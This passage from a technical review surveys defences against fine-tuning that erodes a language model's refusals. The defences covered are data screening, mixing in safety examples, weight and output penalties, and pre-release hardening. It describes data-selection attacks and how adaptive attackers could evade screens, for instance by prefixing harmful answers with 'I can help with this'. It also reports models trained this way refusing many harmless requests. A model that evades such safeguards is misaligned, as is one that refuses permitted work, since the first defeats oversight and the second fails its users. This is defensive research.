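In a data-selection attack, most of the file is damaging, so the same screen would flag a larger share of it. If all of a customer's 100 examples were damaging, the screen would flag 80 and leave 20, compared with about 11% flagged in the ordinary file above. The provider could reject the job because of that high share. A fixed rule such as "remove the riskiest 20%" can't reveal this difference, because it removes the same share from an attacker's file as from an honest one, and it would leave 80 of the attacker's 100 examples. To use the share of flagged examples, a provider would need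 a cut-off set in advance on ordinary data.

An honest customer's unusual file could also cross such a cut-off, because some customers' data trigger more false alarms than others'. In Tulu 3, SimpleLoRIF removed 7.9% of one collection of mathematics problems and 19.4% of another. Within some collections, it tended to remove simple requests for a Python function and worked solutions in which a program had crashed. It tended to keep problems that needed calculus. It also removed English conversations more often than those in other languages. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive and have not tested whether such examples cause the damage.

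The LARF and DataShield screens rank long answers as riskier, whereas in six of the eleven largest parts of Tulu 3, the examples that SimpleLoRIF removed were clearly shorter than those it kept. A customer with long answers could therefore lose much more data under one provider's screen than under another's.

A screen can also remove data that protect the model. SimpleLoRIF discarded about 40% of two Tulu 3 collections meant to teach safe behaviour. When Reddy and colleagues raised the share of Tulu 3 removed from 20% to 40%, the attack success rate on Llama 3.2 1B rose from 30.3% to 39.0%, slightly above the rate with no filter.

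### Dependence on the reference set

The choice of reference set can reverse a ranking. This happened when He and colleagues ranked Dolly examples by similarity to harmful answers alone. A provider using that ranking would have removed the safer examples and trained on the worse ones. Li and colleagues found a similar weakness when ranking examples by activations. Without refusals in the reference set, LARF's top-ranked examples did less damage and its bottom-ranked examples did more.

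SafeTulu is an exception, because it beat the two-sided ranking of He and colleagues on all four models even though its reference set contained only unsafe answers. SimpleLoRIF differs from that ranking in two other ways. It uses the whole answer rather than the first ten tokens, and it compares examples with many clusters of harmful answers rather than with one average. Nobody has tested which difference mattered. The lack of refusals in the reference set may still have led to mistakes. For example, SimpleLoRIF removed a plain one-sentence refusal of a request about illegal pornography, which it might have kept if it had also compared examples with other refusals.

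The subject and size of the reference set also matter, at least for the older method. He and colleagues' main results used harmful examples about illegal activities. When they used hate speech instead, the rate for the highest-ranked Alpaca examples fell from 66.5% to 40.2%, and the rate for the lowest-ranked rose from 3.8% to 11.1%. In a separate comparison, halving the number of harmful examples cut the rate for the top-ranked data from 54.8% to 17.1%, so ranking with the smaller set missed much of the most damaging data.

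GradShield seems less sensitive to the choice of harmful requests, since its scores agreed closely across them. Its safety measure depends only on whether a reply starts with "I" or "Sure", which may vary little with the harmful subject. Reddy and colleagues tried only one reference set.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) avoids the problem by dropping examples with unusually large gradients, which requires no safety data.

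The size of an example's gradient is a cruder signal than its direction. The filter in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* could also discard examples that are merely unfamiliar to the model, which may be the ones a customer most wants it to learn.

### Effects that build up across a file

All of these screens score each example separately, but the model trains on the whole file. If each of 1,000 examples lowered a safety measure by 0.001, no single score would look alarming, yet together they would lower it by about 1. A provider could guard against this by adding up the scores for the file, if the effects are additive.

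They may not, because gradients change as the weights move. In Hu and colleagues' theorem, the error term includes such interactions and grows as training goes on.

The damage also depends on batch size. The 100 GSM8K problems that He and colleagues' method ranked riskiest did much less damage in batches of 50 than in batches of 10 or 20, although the examples and their scores were the same. The researchers suggest this is because the score measures the effect of a single example, and training in small batches is closer to that.

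None of these papers tested a file whose examples each scored low but were harmful in combination. GradShield is better able than the others to catch such a file, because the provider tests the trained model regardless of the scores.

### Scores from another model, and attackers who know the screen

A provider can save a great deal of computing by scoring data with a small model and training a large one. This worked for SafeTulu, where a model with 0.6 billion weights produced the scores and the filtered data helped models from three families, the largest with 8 billion. In the emergent misalignment test, however, the method transferred between models in only one direction. When Reddy and colleagues used the damaged Mistral model to compare the programs with the damaged Qwen model's harmful answers, the AUC was 0.832, almost as good as with Mistral's own answers. When they used the Qwen model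 with Mistral's answers, the AUC was 0.247, so the secure programs usually scored higher than the insecure ones. They suggest that the link between insecure code and general misbehaviour is less direct, and so depends more on the particular model.

Good transfer would also help attackers. The provider has an advantage because an outsider cannot compute gradients or activations on a proprietary model. But if scores from a small open model predict the provider's scores, an *adaptive attacker*, who knows the safeguard and chooses data to get past it, could use the open model to estimate which examples the provider would accept.

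Hu and colleagues came closest to testing such an attacker. Their safety measure treats "I" as the start of a refusal, so they began every harmful answer with "I can help with this". GradShield reduced attack success from 100% without screening to 7%. The result is useful, but the data were still openly harmful, and the researchers only added one fixed phrase, without using the scores.

Li and colleagues point to a similar weakness in screens that use only the first ten tokens of an answer, because they could miss harmful material that comes later. SimpleLoRIF and DataShield use the whole answer, so they avoid this weakness.

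None of the papers tested an attacker who picks harmless examples that damage the model but get low scores from the screen. Such examples probably exist, since the older gradient ranking missed many of the damaging Alpaca examples that DataShield found for Llama 3.1. Running two different screens would make evasion harder but would also cause more false alarms. If each screen wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary examples and their mistakes were independent, together they would wrongly flag 19%.

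## Mixing safety examples into the training data

Some damaging examples will get past any screen. A provider can offset their effect by also training the model on safety examples, which pair harmful requests with safe answers. This doesn't require knowing which of the customer's examples do the damage. The provider has to decide how many safety examples to add, what their answers should contain, and whether to shuffle them into the customer's file or train on them in separate phases. Poorly chosen answers can leave the model less safe than adding no safety examples at all.

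### When the safety examples outweigh the damage

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, write the loss for a mixed file in two parts. If safety examples make up a share $r$ of the file, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda L_{\text{safe}}(\theta), \qquad \lambda = \frac{r}{1-r},$$

where each part is an average over its own examples. A share of 10% gives $\lambda = 0.11$, and a share of 1% gives about 0.01.

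Let $R$ again measure how strongly the model tends to refuse harmful requests. The customer's data push $R$ down by an amount proportional to $d = \nabla L_{\text{task}} \cdot \nabla R$, and the safety examples push it up in proportion to $s = -\nabla L_{\text{safe}} \cdot \nabla R$. A small training step therefore preserves or strengthens refusal when

$$\lambda s \ge d.$$

With five safety examples to 100 customer examples, $\lambda$ is 0.05, so the average safety example has to push 20 times as hard as the average customer example. This is less demanding than it sounds, because the safety examples' gradient grows as refusal weakens. It is very small at first because the aligned model already refuses most harmful requests and so has little loss on these examples.

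Suppose the model refuses with probability $p$, $s = 1 - p$, and $d$ stays at 0.01. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the two sides balance once $p$ has fallen to 0.8. With $\lambda = 0.01$, they would balance only at $p = 0$, so the decline would continue until the model no longer refused at all. Real training is more complicated, partly because $d$ changes as the model learns the customer's task.

All of this assumes that $s$ is positive. If the answer in a safety example is harmless but doesn't refuse, training on it may leave $R$ unchanged or even lower it. If it lowers $R$, adding more such examples lowers it further.

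In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) instead try to reduce $d$ by giving less weight during training to examples that appear harmful. They designed the method for files containing openly harmful data, and it may not pick out harmless examples that do damage.

### Five safety examples against selected data

Guan and colleagues tested mixing by adding 5, 10, 20 or 40 safety examples to the harmless examples they had selected for their damaging effect. The safety examples came from one of two public collections. The Bianchi set, named after its first author, has 2,483 instructions adapted from harmful prompts, with safe answers written by a language model. BeaverTails has more than 330,000 question-and-answer pairs, of which the researchers used only those labelled safe.

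Adding as few as five safety examples to the training data lowered the harmfulness score. Adding more from the Bianchi set lowered it further, while adding more from BeaverTails sometimes raised it slightly. The paper's abstract sounds more pessimistic, since according to it most existing safeguards fail against the attack, but the closing impact statement describes added safety data as potentially useful.

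The answers in the two collections probably explain the difference. Most of the Bianchi answers are refusals. For example, the reply to a request for the worst insults declines and recommends kindness. BeaverTails answers are often neutral. One question-and-answer pair is about how Greenland got its name, which has nothing to do with refusal. In another, the question is how best to take candy from a child, and the answer suggests offering the child a deal. That pair trains the model to go along with a dubious request.

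### Alternating between safety data and customer data

*Lisa*, a method from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, keeps the two kinds of data apart. The provider trains on safety examples for $K_1$ steps, then on the customer's data for $K_2$ steps, and repeats the cycle. In each phase, a penalty discourages the weights from drifting far from where the previous phase left them:

$$\text{safety phase:}\quad \min_\theta\; L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta - \theta_t\|^2,$$

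$$\text{customer phase:}\quad \min_\theta\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta - \tilde\theta_{t+1}\|^2.$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the result of the last customer phase, $\tilde\theta_{t+1}$ is the result of the safety phase that followed it, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a long customer phase can undo what the short safety phase achieved.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods on 5,000 examples, a tenth of them openly harmful and the rest labelled film reviews. After ordinary training, a classifier flagged 51.6% of the model's answers to harmful requests as unsafe. Alternating phases without the penalty on drift lowered the share to 49.0%, a shuffled mix to 43.9%, and Lisa to 40.2%. Since alternation alone did worse than shuffling, Lisa's advantage came from the penalty.

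The model was weakly aligned to begin with, which helps explain why the rate was still as high as 40%. Even when Huang and colleagues spent every step on safety data, the classifier flagged 33.8% of answers. They had used safe BeaverTails examples both to align the model and to protect it during fine-tuning, so Lisa could hardly make the model refuse more firmly than training on those examples alone did.

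When Guan and colleagues ran Lisa on their selected examples with BeaverTails as the safety data, no division of the steps easily prevented the damage. They then switched to a version of BeaverTails whose answers are refusals:

| Share of each 20-step cycle spent on safety data | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.52 |
| 30% | 1.24 |
| 50% | 1.17 |
| 70% | 1.02 |
| 90% | 1.01 |

Without a safeguard, fine-tuning on the selected examples produced scores of about 3.5 to 3.7, compared with 1.18 for the original model. Two safety steps in every 20 therefore removed most of the damage, and an even split removed essentially all of it.

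These results cover only harmfulness, not whether the models still learned from the customer's data. That gap matters most in the last row, where nine steps in ten went to safety. In the original Lisa experiments, models trained at that ratio were nearly as accurate, scoring 94.6% on film reviews compared with 95.1% when only one step in ten went to safety. But those runs made 20 passes over 5,000 examples, so the models still had many steps to learn the task. Guan and colleagues' usual job, five passes over 100 examples in batches of 20, takes only 25 steps.

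### Safety data that make a model less safe

BeaverTails has also backfired in ordinary fine-tuning, with no attacker involved. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 on seven tasks, such as mathematics and translation, with one safety example for every 100 task examples. Fang and colleagues used five tasks, and safety examples made up a tenth of their training file. Both studies measured the share of harmful requests that drew unsafe answers, but they used different tests, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

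| Safety examples added | Zhang and colleagues, 1 per 100 | Fang and colleagues, 10% of the file |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 6.3% |
| BeaverTails | 59.2% | 31.6% |
| Aegis, another public collection | 7.5% | 3.6% |

Adding BeaverTails examples roughly tripled the rate in one study and raised it fivefold in the other, while Aegis examples lowered it in both.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that refusals of harmful requests were the most helpful kind of safety example. They sorted examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it, and added 50 of each kind to 20,000 Alpaca examples. They also paid about $0.70 to have GPT-4o mini write refusals for some 3,000 harmful BeaverTails requests. These refusals protected the model better than ordinary safe BeaverTails pairs at every sample size, although the two sets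 differed in their requests as well as their answers.

The failures with BeaverTails therefore come from the particular safety data used and don't rule out mixing as a method. But picking out refusals is not always enough. In the *DataRx* experiments, Zhang and colleagues tried BeaverTails examples that a classifier had identified as refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly over types of harm. Llama 3's attack success rate was 27.9%, lower than with random BeaverTails examples but still higher than with no safety examples. Even with Aegis, using only the longest answers raised the rate to 53.7%. The researchers suggest that long answers add many tokens without strengthening the refusal, which depends mainly on the first few tokens.

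### Choosing examples that the model needs

A model learns little from a safety example if it would already have refused the request. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this. They sorted harmful Aegis requests by whether the model refused them before fine-tuning, then paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal so that only the requests differed. On all three models they tested, training with the requests the model had answered unsafely gave better protection than training with those it had refused.

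The *DataRx* method turns this into a score. For a request $x$ and answer $a$, let $h_l(x,a)$ be the activation at the end of the answer in layer $l$. Let $c_l^{\text{refuse}}$ and $c_l^{\text{comply}}$ be the average activations for 100 refusing and 100 complying answers to harmful requests. A refusal score averages over all $N$ layers:

$$Q(x,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\left[\cos\big(h_l(x,a), c_l^{\text{refuse}}\big) - \cos\big(h_l(x,a), c_l^{\text{comply}}\big)\right].$$

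The provider has the model write its own answer $a_{\text{own}}$ to each harmful request and ranks the safety examples by

$$Q(x, a_{\text{safe}}) - Q(x, a_{\text{own}}).$$

A high score means the supplied answer refuses and the model's own answer doesn't. At one safety example per 100, Llama 3's attack success rate was 13.7% with BeaverTails examples chosen this way and 59.2% with random ones. With Aegis examples, the rates were 4.3% and 7.5%. Mistral, whose original safety training was weak, still answered 62.4% of harmful requests after training with the chosen BeaverTails examples.

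In *GR-SAP*, the model generates its own safety data. It writes harmful requests and answers them, a second model finds the unsafe answers, and the researchers replace these with safe ones. They then mix requests the model had answered unsafely with ones it had answered safely, in equal numbers where possible. Making these examples 10% of the training data lowered Llama 3's rate of harmful answers from 6.3% to 0.6%. Performance on the customer's task usually dropped only slightly, but Mistral's accuracy on one set of language puzzles fell from 82.4% to 73.1%.

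Fang and colleagues could compare the generated data with a developer's original safety data only for OLMo 2, because its training data are public. The rate of harmful answers was 0.5% with the generated data, 0.6% with the original data and about 1% with neither. A provider that trained its own model already has the original data, and this evidence suggests it could mix in a sample instead of repeating the whole safety training after each fine-tuning job.

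Both methods tailor the safety examples to the model rather than to the customer's file. Both papers tested the methods on ordinary tasks and used no data chosen to do damage.

### Large files and uncovered harms

Five safety examples helped when the file held 100 others. The same proportion for a file of 20,000 would be 1,000 safety examples. Pham and colleagues measured what happens with fewer, using harmful requests reworked to get past refusals:

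| Safety examples added to 20,000 | Attack success, random choice | Attack success, refusals spread over harm types |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Without safety examples, the rate was about 58%, so adding 50 did little. (The paper's abstract attributes a 41% reduction in harmfulness to adding 0.05% more data, but that result used 100 examples, which is 0.5%.) A provider that always added the same small number would give a customer with a large file much less protection. Keeping safety examples at a fixed share of the training data avoids this, and a 10% share increases the number of training examples by only about 11%.

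Covering many types of harm helped most when safety examples were scarce. Narrow coverage may also explain why adding more Aegis examples sometimes made the model less safe in the *DataRx* study. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model learned the particular risks in those examples too closely and missed the broader boundary.

A larger share of safety examples cannot make up for choosing unsuitable ones. Fang and colleagues give a bound on the safety lost in fine-tuning. One term in the bound is proportional to $1/\lambda$ and shrinks as the share rises. The other terms depend on how much the added data differ from the original safety data, and raising the share does not shrink them.

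### Matching the customer's format

Safety examples can also fail because their style differs from the rest of the file. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) found in *When Style Breaks Safety* that a model fine-tuned on harmless lists becomes especially likely to answer harmful requests for lists, and that the same happens with poems. Their safeguard, SafeStyle, rewrites the safety examples in the customer's style. For a file with mixed styles, GPT-4o extracts common phrases from the customer's prompts and works some into each safety example.

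They added 50 Bianchi examples to each training set, either as written or in the matching style. The single-style sets had 10,000 examples each. The table gives the percentage-point change in attack success from before to after fine-tuning.

| Model and training data | No safety examples | 50 as written | 50 in matching style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, legal documents | +70.5 | +44.5 | −6.4 |
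| Llama 3.1 8B, poems | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, lists | +26.9 | +4.4 | −0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | +41.6 | −3.7 | −4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Alpaca | +17.8 | +4.0 | −1.8 |

In the first three rows, the harmful test requests had the same style as the training data, so a mismatch should hurt most there. On Dolly and Alpaca, whose prompts vary more, the safety examples worked almost as well without being changed. Xiao and colleagues didn't test data selected to cause damage, but many of the most damaging Alpaca examples are lists, so matching the format seems a sensible precaution.

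*Do as I do (Safely)* (2024) introduced an earlier method that paraphrases the safety examples to imitate the customer's data more generally. In Xiao and colleagues' legal-document test with Qwen, it did no better than leaving the examples as written (+43.6 against +44.5). It did much better in the *DataRx* experiments, where paraphrasing random BeaverTails examples cut Llama 3's attack success rate from 59.2% to 20.5%, but this only brought the rate back to what it would have been with no safety examples.

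Hsiung and colleagues found that refusal is more fragile when the safety data resemble the customer's file. Their finding concerns safety data used before the model's release, so it does not count against SafeStyle, which mixes in safety data during fine-tuning. *Pharmacist* (2025) points out that choosing dissimilar safety data before release requires knowing the customer's file. A provider that adds the data during fine-tuning already has that file.

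### Refusing too much

A model that has learned to refuse more may also refuse harmless requests. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B on three tasks in turn, mixing 500 safety examples into the 5,000 examples for each task. Attack success ended an average of 51.1 points below the original model's. But refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose by 53.4 points, even though 150 of the 500 safety examples showed the model giving helpful answers to harmless requests.

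They compared this with training the model to reproduce the original model's outputs on the same 500 examples. If $z_\theta$ and $z_{\theta^*}$ are the raw scores that the new and original models give to each possible next token, the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\overline{\big(z_\theta - z_{\theta^*}\big)^2} + \beta L_{\text{safe}}(\theta),$$

where the bar denotes an average over tokens and examples. Ordinary mixing sets $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, and output matching sets $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. With matching alone, attack success ended 5.4 points below the original model's and over-refusal 5.1 points above it.

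Output matching stops changing the model once it behaves as it originally did, whereas training on supplied refusals can make it refuse much more than it originally did. Matching is therefore better for a model that was safe to begin with. Mistral was not originally safe, so matching preserved much of its willingness to answer harmful requests. Using both terms reduced over-refusal but lost some of the gain in safety.

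The customer's task scores changed little under any of these methods, so a provider that measured only those scores would miss the over-refusal. Customers would notice it, especially those who had fine-tuned the model to stop needless refusals. Pham et al. and Zhang et al. also found that over-refusal tends to rise with the amount of safety data, which limits how far a provider can raise $\lambda$ as a precaution.

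### A customer who expects the mix

Guan and colleagues selected their examples without regard to any safety data the provider might add, so it is unclear how well mixing would hold up against an adaptive attacker, who might try to cause damage in formats or subjects that the safety examples don't cover. *Do as I do (Safely)* includes a related test, on a file that combined several ways of prompting the model towards compliance. The paraphrased safety examples reflected and countered all of them, but the test did not involve a customer who had planned around the paraphrasing.

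The provider has an advantage because it can choose the safety examples after seeing the file. SafeStyle does this, but its sample of common phrases could miss a rare format, so a provider might also keep some unaltered safety examples in the mix. The provider could also keep its safety collection private and draw a new sample for each job.

If customers can fine-tune the same model several times, the protection also has to cover repeated jobs. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned Mistral and Llama 3 on three tasks in all six possible orders. Without safety examples, average attack success ended above the original level for both models. When they added safety examples to every job and also trained the model to match the original model's outputs, average attack success ended below the original level.

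## Limiting how far training moves the model, and repairing it afterwards

A provider can also leave the customer's data alone and work on the weights. It can keep the model close to the aligned one during training, start from a model that the developer has made harder to damage, or correct the weights afterwards. Guan and colleagues list all three approaches, but on their selected examples they tested only moderation, adding safety data, Lisa and different learning rates, so their paper can't show that weight limits, hardening or repair fail against a data-selection attack.

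The comparison tables in other papers don't show it either. Hu and colleagues tested one repair method, Safe LoRA, on files containing openly harmful data or obedience examples. Nguyen and colleagues compared hardening methods on files in which up to a quarter of the examples were openly harmful, and on one file of ordinary mathematics problems. Li and colleagues compared only ways of ranking data.

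*CSULoRA* (2026) gives one reason for this gap. It found that harmless fine-tuning weakened safety inconsistently across datasets and settings, so it mixed 1,000 unsafe examples into 19,000 ordinary ones to get a dependable effect. That makes methods easier to compare, but it favours those that work by recognising openly harmful data. Without direct tests, the best way to predict how a method would handle selected harmless data is to examine its assumptions about the damage.

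### Penalising movement of the weights

The simplest form of regularisation adds a penalty on the distance between the new weights $\theta$ and the aligned weights $\theta^*$:

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta - \theta^*\|^2.$$

Suppose the gradient of the customer's loss stays constant at $g$. Training then settles where

$$\theta - \theta^* = -\frac{g}{\mu}.$$

Doubling $\mu$ halves the movement but leaves its direction unchanged. If $R$ again measures the tendency to refuse, $R$ changes by about $-g \cdot \nabla R/\mu$, while the customer's loss falls by about $\|g\|^2/\mu$. With $g = (0.3, 0.9)$, $\nabla R = (-1, 0.5)$ and $\mu = 1$, refusal drops by 0.15 and the customer's loss by 0.90. With $\mu = 2$, the drops are 0.075 and 0.45, so the stronger penalty halves both the damage to refusal and the learning.

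The trade-off is milder in real training, because most of the customer's gain may come early, and a moderate penalty would then sacrifice little of it. But the penalty doesn't favour safety over skill. It uses no harmful data, so it has no basis for separating dangerous changes to the model from useful ones.

A provider can instead restrict movement only in the directions that matter for safety. SaLoRA does this for adapters, and in the *CSULoRA* comparison it computes those directions from 64 safety samples. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested SaLoRA on ordinary harmless data and on data that were 5% openly harmful. After the harmless training, a small Llama model refused 99% of harmful requests with SaLoRA and 95% with a standard adapter, up from 82% before training. The standard adapter also raised the refusal rate, so there was no damage for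 SaLoRA to prevent. After training on the partly harmful data, attacks succeeded 84% of the time on Llama and 88% on Qwen with SaLoRA, compared with 94% to 96% without it.

The paper recommends SaLoRA for preventing accidental damage rather than for stopping attacks. That may be sensible, but the harmless data in the test did no damage, which weakens the case for this use.

### Whether damaging updates share a direction

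Some methods take the dangerous direction from openly harmful data. *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025) starts from the difference between the losses on safe and harmful answers,

$$L_{\text{safety}}(\theta) = L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) - L_{\text{harmful}}(\theta),$$

and defines the harmful direction as the gradient of this difference. A step that way makes safe answers less likely relative to harmful ones, and the method steers training away from it.

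*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) corrects each update instead. In the standard form of gradient surgery, the trainer compares the customer's gradient $g$ with the gradient $s$ of a safety loss. If the two conflict, meaning $g \cdot s < 0$, it removes the conflicting part:

$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot s}{\|s\|^2}\, s.$$

The SafeGrad method had an average harmful score of 4.02 across training files with different shares of harmful data. It may work less well on harmless data. Guo and colleagues found that even the examples least similar to harmful data could break a model's refusals. If those examples don't conflict with the safety gradient at the start of training, gradient surgery has nothing to remove.

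Wang and colleagues compared how training on each of four datasets changed the weights of Llama-3.1-8B. The first dataset had 100 harmless prompts that the aligned model tended to refuse, paired with harmless answers. The second had the same answers with the original, ordinary prompts. The other two, LLM-LAT and Shadow Alignment, were openly harmful. After 25 training steps, they measured the cosine similarities between the changes in one group of attention weights, first over the whole group and then over the 5% of weights on which the two harmless runs differed most.

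| Training runs compared | All weights in the group | Selected 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging harmless and ordinary harmless | 0.62 | −0.06 |
| Damaging harmless and LLM-LAT | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Ordinary harmless and LLM-LAT | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Damaging harmless and Shadow Alignment | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Ordinary harmless and Shadow Alignment | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| LLM-LAT and Shadow Alignment | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The damaging and ordinary runs moved the weights in broadly the same direction, as expected when both teach the model identical answers. The drop from 0.62 to −0.06 arises partly because the researchers picked the weights on which those two runs disagreed most. It doesn't show that the damage is in those weights.

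The last row is more of a problem for methods that rely on a known harmful direction. The similarity between the two openly harmful datasets was 0.26, slightly lower than the 0.30 between the damaging harmless data and one of them. A harmful direction taken from one harmful dataset would therefore be a poor guide even to the other.

If the provider removed the part of the damaging update from harmless data that pointed along the LLM-LAT update, the similarity of 0.14 means the remainder would keep $\sqrt{1 - 0.14^2}$, or 99%, of its length. The ordinary update would lose even less. The small part removed might still matter a lot for refusal, since cosine similarity measures direction, not damage. The result also comes from only one model, one group of weights and an early point in training. It gives a provider little reason to trust a direction it hasn't tested on harmless data.

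### Penalising changes in the answers

Weights matter only through what the model writes, so a provider can penalise changes in its output probabilities instead. For each position $t$ in the customer's answers, the trainer compares the aligned model's probabilities for the next token with the new model's:

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \beta\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid x, a_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, a_{<t})\big)}.$$

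The bar denotes an average over the customer's prompts $x$ and the positions in their answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens $v$. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they diverge.

The penalty is weak because the trainer calculates it on the customer's prompts, none of which is a harmful request. For example, suppose a model has only two possible openings for any answer. On a customer's request for a list, training might raise the probability of starting with "1." from 0.6 to 0.7, a divergence of 0.02. On a harmful request, the same training might lower the probability of starting with a refusal from 0.98 to 0.40. That divergence would be 0.81, but the penalty doesn't include it.

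Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior much more on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues gave one of their damaged Llama models 200 unseen ordinary instructions. It refused 3.5% of them, compared with 3.0% for the aligned model. After the same training, its harmfulness score on AdvBench was 2.82, up from 1.01. Refusal rates are a cruder measure than output probabilities, so the penalty might have registered changes that the refusal count missed. Still, a provider that monitored only ordinary prompts would have seen little wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones internally, which would allow a model to behave differently on the two.

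The penalty should work better when the customer's own prompts trigger refusals. On the training prompts in Wang and colleagues' damaging dataset, the model's refusal rate fell from 34.2% to 1.9%, a change that the penalty would measure and limit. On the Alpaca examples that He and colleagues selected, the rate fell only from 2% to 1%. An output penalty may therefore do more to stop a hospital from correcting needless refusals than to stop a data-selection attack.

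The obvious remedy is to hold the model's behaviour steady on harmful requests too. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did something similar by matching the original model's outputs on safety examples. *Safety Anchor* (2026) uses only eight harmful requests as fixed points, called anchors. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on files in which 5% to 30% of the examples were openly harmful. The average harmful score was 68.95 after ordinary fine-tuning and 6.10 with the anchors, while accuracy on the customer's task fell only from 95.3% to 94.4%.

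The anchors are requests with no harmful answers attached, so the provider doesn't have to know in advance what a harmful weight change looks like. That makes the approach more promising against selected harmless data than one built on a harmful direction. Its weakness is that eight requests can't represent every subject on which a model might stop refusing.

### Holding the first words in place

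Qi, Panda and colleagues designed a narrower penalty around their finding that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of an answer. For each token in the customer's answer, let

$$\Delta_t = \log \frac{p_\theta(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})}{p_{\theta^*}(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})},$$

which measures how much more likely training has made that token. The method replaces the token's usual loss with

$$-\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log \sigma(\beta_t \Delta_t),$$

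where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $2\,(1 - \sigma(\beta_t \Delta_t))$. At the start of training $\Delta_t$ is zero, the multiplier is 1, and the model learns normally. As the token becomes more likely, the multiplier shrinks, and it shrinks faster when $\beta_t$ is large. The researchers therefore gave the early tokens larger values of $\beta_t$ than the later ones.

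Suppose training has raised a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.1. With $\beta_t = 2$, the multiplier is about 0.02, so further training hardly changes that probability. With $\beta_t = 0.1$, the multiplier is still about 0.89. The model can keep learning the body of the answer after its opening has nearly stopped changing.

In the 2024 experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat, this constraint cut the attack success rate from 88.9% to 4.6% after training on openly harmful data, and from 23.4% to 3.2% after training on the SAMSum chat summaries. A gradual start to training alone did almost as well on SAMSum, so the constraint added protection mainly against harmful data.

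This defence requires no harmful examples. It acts on the large early gradients that may explain why some harmless data do damage, so it might work reasonably well on selected lists or other answers with unusual openings, though Qi, Panda and colleagues didn't test it on them. It could be a nuisance for customers who want one-word labels, because the first token is then the whole answer. Wang and colleagues note that later attacks have got past defences that act only on an answer's first words.

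### Gentler training and averaged weights

A provider can lower the learning rate or stop training sooner at no extra expense and without knowing what harmful data look like. Both measures fit the evidence that aggressive training settings cause much of the damage from harmless data. However, they may leave the model less skilled at the customer's task.

An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues gives some idea of how much accuracy is lost by limiting training. They fine-tuned a hardened Llama 2 model on files of different sizes, each made up of one-fifth openly harmful examples and four-fifths school mathematics problems. With 500 examples, the model solved 13.3% of test problems, and a classifier flagged 1.6% of its answers to harmful requests. With 2,500 examples, it solved 19.9%, but the classifier flagged 44.5%. Limiting the training to the smaller file would have kept the model much safer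 but reduced its final accuracy by a third. The trade-off may be milder for harmless data, since the gradual start on SAMSum did not reduce task performance.

Training that changes a model only slightly can also preserve earlier damage. Guan and colleagues took a Llama 2 model that fine-tuning on selected examples had made less safe, and trained it again on 2,000 clinical questions. Its harmfulness score ended at 3.39 with the lowest of three learning rates and 2.78 with the highest. A model trained only on the clinical questions scored 1.31. If a service lets customers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, it should measure how far the model has moved from the original aligned model each time, because a limit measured from an already damaged model would help preserve the damage.

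Weight averaging applies a limit after training. The provider mixes the aligned and fine-tuned weights,

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta^* + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ft}},$$

so that $\alpha = 0.5$ undoes half of every weight change. This takes little computation, and the provider can try several values of $\alpha$ without training again. If the effects of training were proportional to the movement, averaging would have the same drawback as the distance penalty and give back equal shares of damage and skill. It pays off when the two follow different curves, for example if the model has most of the customer's skill by the halfway point but loses its refusals only near the end.

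Li and colleagues mention merging models as one way to restore safety, but they don't test it, and neither do Guan and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues. So although merging takes little compute, there is no evidence for or against using it to repair models fine-tuned on selected harmless data.

### Hardening the model before release

Hardening happens during the original safety training, before any customer uploads a file, so the developer does it once and it applies to every fine-tuning job. Nguyen and colleagues describe several earlier versions. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal representations during safety training so that the model learns to refuse despite the disturbance. RepNoise pushes the model's representations of harmful data towards random noise. TAR trains the model so that its loss on harmful answers stays high even after harmful fine-tuning. Booster simulates a step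 of harmful training and trains the model to gain less from it. All of these except Vaccine need harmful answers to train on.

Antibody, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, builds on Booster. It tries to put the model in a region where the loss on harmful answers is flat, meaning that small movements of the weights hardly change it. The researchers measure the lack of flatness as

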